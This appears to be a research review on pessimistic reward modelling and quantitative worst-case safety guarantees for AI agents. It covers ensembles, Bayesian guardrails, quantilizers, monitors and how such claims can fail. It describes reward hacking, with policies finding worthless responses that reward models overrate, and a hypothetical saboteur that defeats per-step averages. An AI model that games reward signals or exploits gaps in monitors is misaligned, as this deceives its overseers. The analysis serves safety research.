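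One set of tests used best-of-$n$ sampling, where the policy generates $n$ responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Compared with one reward model, ensembles improved the final quality by about 30% with clean data and 75% with noisy data. Some of the gain came from having five models, since averaging their scores also helped. But with noisy data, averaging led to overoptimisation, while taking the minimum did not.

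When Coste and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning, taking the minimum reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when they added a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which significantly reduced quality. They did not test choosing one worst model for the whole policy.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) compares its method, AdvPO, with one that has the same estimate of uncertainty but applies a separate penalty to each response. AdvPO is close to the method of Zhu and colleagues, but takes its features from the last layer of a neural reward model. Its reference point is an acceptable response to each prompt. GPT-4 judged 200 dialogues and 100 summaries, and people decided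 the cases where its verdict was a tie or depended on the order of the responses.

| AdvPO's opponent | Dialogues: win / tie / loss (%) | Summaries: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate penalty for each response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| No pessimism, with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

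AdvPO clearly beat the pointwise method, which applies separate penalties, but only AdvPO used reference responses. On summaries, AdvPO beat a version of itself without reference responses by an even wider margin. Zhang and colleagues don't report a direct comparison between that version and the pointwise method, so the results don't show how much using a single worst model contributed to AdvPO's advantage.

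### Pointwise pessimism since 2025

Pointwise methods remain common. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a lower confidence limit for each response in best-of-$n$ sampling, and proves that the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also subtracts a penalty from each response's score, using an uncertainty estimate designed to detect unusual responses.

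Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these rules from one formula,

$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}\right],$$

where the expectation is over plausible rewards for that response. It describes an adversary who pays a charge for making the reward distribution worse, as in Hansen and Sargent's approach, but who acts on each response separately. A very large $\beta$ gives the average score and a very small one gives the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the average minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance.

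In the two-prompt example with both models equally likely, the formula favours the bold answer if $\beta$ is above about 1.2 and the safe one if it is below. The right choice depends on whether the errors are linked across prompts, which $\beta$ does not represent. Applying the same formula to the policy's average score under each model would give 0.5 for the bold policy at every $\beta$. The formula can also penalise variance too heavily. At $\beta=0.2$ it gives the bold answer $0.5-0.625=-0.125$, which is lower than its score under either model.

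Other recent methods pick one worst reward function for the whole policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give a policy low scores while still fitting the human comparisons. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers every reward function that has a given correlation with the learned one. The correlation requirement applies to the whole function, so the adversary cannot choose the worst reward in each state independently.

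*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) shows that pointwise pessimism can fail completely. A version of its example has 1,000 equally likely prompts, each with a first and a second response. The first response is always good except perhaps at one unknown prompt, where the second is good instead. At every other prompt, the second response may be good or bad. For any prompt, some plausible reward function makes the first response bad and another makes the second bad. The pointwise minimum is therefore 0 for both responses, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. But no plausible reward function makes the first response bad at more than one prompt, so always choosing the first response succeeds at least 99.9% of the time.

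Pointwise pessimism does work in another of their examples. Each prompt has a numbered list of responses, and all responses up to an unknown cutoff are good. If an agent sees several candidates and knows that at least one is good, the lowest-numbered one must be good. The pointwise minimum correctly gives a score of 1 to that response alone. Hanneke and colleagues propose a different general method, which learns to compare pairs of responses and then runs a tournament among the candidates.

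These arguments for a single worst model assume that the set contains the true reward function, which is unlikely for an ensemble of a few trained models. The pointwise minimum is safe under a weaker assumption, that for each response at least one member does not overrate it. This can be a different member for each response. Even this weaker assumption may fail. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that models with different seeds do not necessarily make different errors on the responses that optimisation finds. If every member overrates the same bad response, both kinds of minimum will be too high.

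Optimisation can make the errors differ by prompt. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on recorded data led to more reward hacking when the model then trained online against the average score of an ensemble. The policy soon found responses that some members scored too highly but others did not. Suppose an ensemble has three members, and on each prompt the policy finds a worthless response that two of them score as 1 and the other as 0. If each member gives the 0 on a third of the prompts, all three give the policy an average of 0.67, so the single worst model does too. The pointwise minimum gives it 0, which is correct.

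## What should a worst-case claim about an AI agent say?

Pessimism about a learned goal protects an agent's score. A safety claim usually concerns a harmful event that could happen at any point in a run, and it has the form

$$\Pr_{\pi,P}\left[\text{harm within }T\text{ steps}\right]\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal{P}.$$

Whichever environment in the set $\mathcal{P}$ the agent meets, its policy $\pi$ causes harm during the run with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

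Such claims are still rare for agents built on language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify their behaviour, recommends stating safety properties as probabilities, but only one of the studies it covers does so. The survey's own example is that the probability of an agent accessing data without authenticating should be below 0.01. That limit could apply to each access or to a whole run, and these are very different guarantees.

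### From one step to a whole run

Suppose that at every step, given that no harm has occurred so far, the chance of harm is at most $d$. The chance of completing $T$ steps safely is the product of the chances of completing each step safely given that the earlier ones were safe. It is therefore at least $(1-d)^T$, so

$$\Pr[\text{harm within }T\text{ steps}]\le1-(1-d)^T.$$

This does not require the steps to be statistically independent, because the product rule for conditional probabilities holds for any events.

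A developer who records how often harm occurs at each step, averaged over many runs, learns something weaker. If the developer knows only that the average risk at each step is at most $d$, the best general bound on the risk of harm over $T$ steps is $Td$. Suppose a saboteur secretly picks one of 10,000 steps at random and causes harm there. The average risk at each step is 1 in 10,000, yet every run contains harm. The risk at a step, given that all earlier steps were safe, is much higher late in the run, and if the first 9,999 steps were safe, harm at the last step is certain.

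With $d$ at 1 in 10,000 and $T=10{,}000$, the conditional bound is 63% and the bound from averages is 100%, which is no guarantee. The two bounds are nearly equal when the total risk is small. To keep the total risk below 1% over 10,000 steps, $d$ has to be about 1 in a million under either bound.

Both figures can be far too high if failures share a cause, such as the hidden flaw described in an earlier section, but a developer has to model that cause to claim a lower figure.

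The permitted risk can vary between steps. Suppose a monitor calculates an upper bound on each action's risk, given everything that has happened so far, and blocks any action that would take the running total above $\varepsilon$. If the bounds are correct, the expected number of harmful events is at most $\varepsilon$, and so is the probability of any harm. The agent can then use most of the permitted risk on one important action.

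### World models that vary step by step

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a general design for AI systems with quantitative guarantees. A world model describes the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks the system against both. In the formal version, the world model gives a set of possible next-state distributions for each state and action, which makes it sa-rectangular. It can also represent people as sets of possible behaviours.

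Letting a reviewer's behaviour vary separately at each step can leave out what the developer knows about that reviewer. Suppose an agent alternates between 50 code changes and 50 payments, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, independently of the rest. One person reviews them all. That person catches either every error in code and none in payments, or the reverse, but the developer does not know which. In both cases the reviewer misses any errors in 50 of the actions, so the probability of harm is $1-0.999^{50}$, or 4.9%. If the reviewer's behaviour can vary separately at each step, the worst case is a reviewer who misses every error, and the probability rises to 9.5%.

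The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme, to make quantitative guarantees practical. In November 2025, ARIA called off the next phase of the programme's machine-learning research because it expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary capabilities soon anyway. It has since expanded its work on tools and shifted towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight new projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

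Assuming the worst case separately at each step suits much of this work. An attacker can often choose each input to a program separately, so a proof that allows for this is no more pessimistic than necessary. If the proof rules out a violation completely, the risk is zero at each step and therefore zero overall, however many steps there are and however they are linked.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) applies this idea to language-model agents. The agent writes its actions as code in a restricted form of the programming language Scala, and a type checker rejects code that forges access rights or exceeds its permissions. Agents restricted this way showed no significant loss in task performance on two benchmarks. The guarantee holds whatever code the model writes, but it covers only harms that the permissions exclude, so an agent with permission to make payments can still pay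 the wrong person.

### The worst theory for each action

Most harms depend on facts about the world that nobody can prove. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that learns about these facts. It starts with a list of theories, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

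The guardrail goes through the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if the action's risk under any kept theory exceeds a threshold $C$.

Let $p^*$ be the prior probability of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha<\delta p^*$, the guardrail keeps the true theory on its list at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$. This holds because the reciprocal of the true theory's probability does not rise on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. As long as the true theory remains on the list, the highest risk estimate is at least the true risk.

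The allowance $\delta$ covers all steps together, but the threshold $C$ applies to each action. Combining them gives

$$\Pr[\text{harm within }T\text{ steps}]\le\delta+1-(1-C)^T.$$

Bengio and colleagues point out that a risk of 0.1 per action compounds to 93% over 25 actions. In their experiments, an agent chose among ten slot-machine arms and died if a reward exceeded a set limit. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths with $C=0.1$.

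The machine had 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely at first, so for $\delta=5\%$ the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below about 1 in 20,000. Guardrails with $\alpha$ close to zero blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, they blocked few actions, and the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the risk over all the theories, a method that lacks the theorem's guarantee.

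The guardrail can also use a different theory for each action, even though only one theory is true. With the hundred alternating doors, combining its estimates could give an 87% chance of failure, although no single value of $p$ gives a chance above 64%.

The theorem would also support the lower figure. Its proof requires only that the true theory stay on the list, so the guardrail could calculate the risk of a whole plan under each theory and take the highest result. Each theory would then have to predict everything the agent might do during the plan, and the agent would have to carry out the plan.

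### One world-model for the whole future

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives a bound that covers an agent's whole lifetime. At each step, the agent collects its most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then finds the plan with the best worst case among these models, where each worst case uses one model for the plan's entire future. A trusted mentor acts instead if the agent cannot guarantee any reward, and sometimes when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

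Let $E$ be a catastrophe that has never happened. The proof uses a world-model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on. Until $E$ happens, the model and the true world give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities never changes. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent keeps this model in its set, and an action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor.

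If the imagined model has prior probability $w_E$, the chance that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

This bound does not depend on the length of the run. But if $w_E$ is 1 in a million, a limit of 1% requires the set to cover all but a hundred-millionth of the agent's belief. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act for a period first could raise the probability of the true model. The bound also applies to one catastrophe at a time, so a developer who wants to exclude many has to add up the bounds.

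As in the urn example, an agent that updates each model by Bayes' rule and replans at every step may abandon an earlier plan. This does not affect the safety bound, which depends only on what the agent avoids at each step. But the agent generally can't be computed, and it is guaranteed to match the mentor's performance only in the long run.

A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, but it can still behave differently from the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it picks the higher-reward action more than half the time. The mentor would almost never produce such a sequence, even though it might have taken any single action in it.

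### Staying close to human behaviour

A quantilizer limits how far an agent can depart from such a baseline. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the idea, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The agent starts with a distribution over actions, such as the actions people usually take, and chooses at random from the best fraction $q$ of that distribution. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so

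$$\Pr[\text{harm}]\le\frac1q\,\Pr[\text{harm under the baseline}].$$

The developer does not need to know which actions are harmful. If people cause harm in 1 run in 1,000, a quantilizer that selects whole plans with $q=0.1$ causes it in at most 1 run in 100.

The bound is much weaker if the agent selects each action separately, because a sequence of $T$ actions can then become up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely. Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions at random, and one particular sequence of answers would be disastrous. They produce it with probability $2^{-100}$. An agent that picks from the better half of all sequences produces it with probability at most $2^{-99}$. But an agent that picks from the better half of the answers to each question has only one option each time, so it might produce the disastrous sequence with certainty.

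Selecting whole plans reduces performance somewhat. Suppose the agent makes two choices, each worth between 0 and 1, and the values of people's choices are spread evenly over that range.

| Method | Average total score | Largest possible increase in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Copy people | 1.00 | None |
| Choose from the best eighth of pairs | 1.67 | 8 times |
| Choose from the best eighth each time | 1.88 | 64 times |
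| Choose from the best 35% each time | 1.65 | 8 times |

For the same limit on harm, selecting pairs does slightly better than selecting each action separately. Most of the extra score in the third row comes from accepting a weaker limit.

If every harm comes from a single action and the harms add up, selecting each action separately multiplies the total expected harm by at most $1/q$. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes an assumption of this kind and treats harm as an unknown penalty in the reward. An agent can then find the best policy in polynomial time. But the assumption excludes harm that depends on a combination of steps, unless the state records the combination. For the yes-or-no questions, the state would have to include all the answers so far.

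Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that limiting optimisation in this general way is worthwhile, because it would restrict all of an agent's planning and significantly reduce performance.

### Guarantees for language-model agents

*ProbGuard* (2025) is the only study of probabilistic safety in the survey of language-model agents. It models an agent and its surroundings as a system that moves randomly between states, and uses this model to predict violations. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the model is a Markov chain with statistical bounds on the learning error.

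Such bounds do not account for a shared cause that the states leave out. For the three safeguards with the hidden flaw, a chain whose states record only which safeguard is in use would multiply their average failure rates, and more data would only make the wrong estimate more precise. If the states also recorded earlier failures, the chain could represent how one failure makes the next more likely.

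*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) bounds the risk of an agent's whole run without assuming independence. Its method checks the agent's tool calls against rules that can depend on uncertain judgements, such as whether a file is sensitive, and computes the bound by optimising over joint probability distributions. According to the paper, assuming independence can severely underestimate the risk when an agent chains tools together.

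The resulting bound can be loose. If the developer knows nothing about how a redaction tool's misses relate to a filter's, the bound has to cover the case where both always miss the same names.

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) examines an agent's more probable courses of action and measures how much of their probability falls on safe ones. It assumes that the agent's tool calls fully determine the environment's responses. The uncertainty set therefore contains only one environment, and a perfect score gives no assurance of safety if a website responds differently tomorrow.

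### What a claim has to disclose

A single percentage can leave out important assumptions. For the agent with one reviewer, the table gives the worst-case probability of harm under different assumptions about the reviewer.

| Assumption about the reviewer | Worst-case probability of harm |
|---|---|
| One of the two kinds, for the whole run | 4.9% |
| The kind can change at every step, before anyone can predict whether code or a payment comes next | 4.9% |
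| The kind can change at every step, and code and payments alternate predictably | 9.5% |
| The kind can change at every step, after the agent has acted | 9.5% |

In the second row, each action is equally likely to be code or a payment, so an adversary who has to choose first is wrong half the time.

A developer who claims 4.9% should therefore say which reviewers the set contains and that the same unknown reviewer checks both code and payments. The developer should also say whether the reviewer can change during the run and what can influence that change. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether the guarantee covers a team in which one reviewer hands over to another at lunchtime.

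The developer should also state whether the figure is a certified upper bound or only the highest rate of harm that testers found. If the bound depends on data, the developer should report its confidence level separately from the probability of harm, because even with 99% confidence that the risk is below 1%, the true risk could be higher.

Finally, the claim must state the length of the run and whether any limit per step holds regardless of what has happened so far. If the 1 in 1,000 error rate is only an average, the errors may be linked, and the bound on the chance of at least one error in 50 unchecked actions is 5% instead of 4.9%. The difference is small here, but over 1,000 unchecked actions the bound would be 100% instead of 63%.

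### When the true environment is outside the set

The most serious objection to any worst-case claim is that the developer may have left the true environment off the agent's list of theories. Bengio and colleagues, like Cohen and Hutter, assume that it is on the list with a prior probability above zero. If it is not, more data may lead the agent to the theory that best predicts its observations, but that theory can still underestimate a rare harm.

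Ignoring the links between steps gives some protection. If the reviewer misses every error, the 4.9% claim is false, but the rectangular figure of 9.5% still holds because the extension happens to include this reviewer. It combines one person who misses payment errors with another who misses code errors. But the extension cannot include behaviour that no member of the original set shows at any step. If the agent's error rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, a reviewer who misses every error lets harm through in 63% of runs, and both claims fail.

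A developer can instead add an explicit margin. Suppose that for every state and action, some environment in the set gives next-step probabilities that differ from the true ones by at most $\eta$, in the sense that moving a share $\eta$ of the probability would make them equal. If it is the same environment throughout, the true probability of harm is at most

$$\varepsilon+T\eta.$$

Over a run of 10,000 steps, an error of 1 in a million per step adds at most 1 percentage point. This margin covers small errors everywhere, including ones that no recombination of known environments would produce, but keeping it small over a long run requires a very accurate model.

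Another option is to specify less. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, so that no theory has to describe the whole world correctly. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses have a similar purpose. A hypothesis that specifies less is more likely to be true, but it gives the adversary more freedom.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also proposes checking during operation for signs that the world model is wrong. Such a check could reveal that a reviewer misses more errors than expected, if someone finds those errors, but it can't reveal a mistake that has no visible effect before the harm. Cohen and Hutter's imagined world is identical to the true one until the catastrophe, so no earlier observation can distinguish the two. The agent avoids the catastrophe only because that world was in its set from the start.
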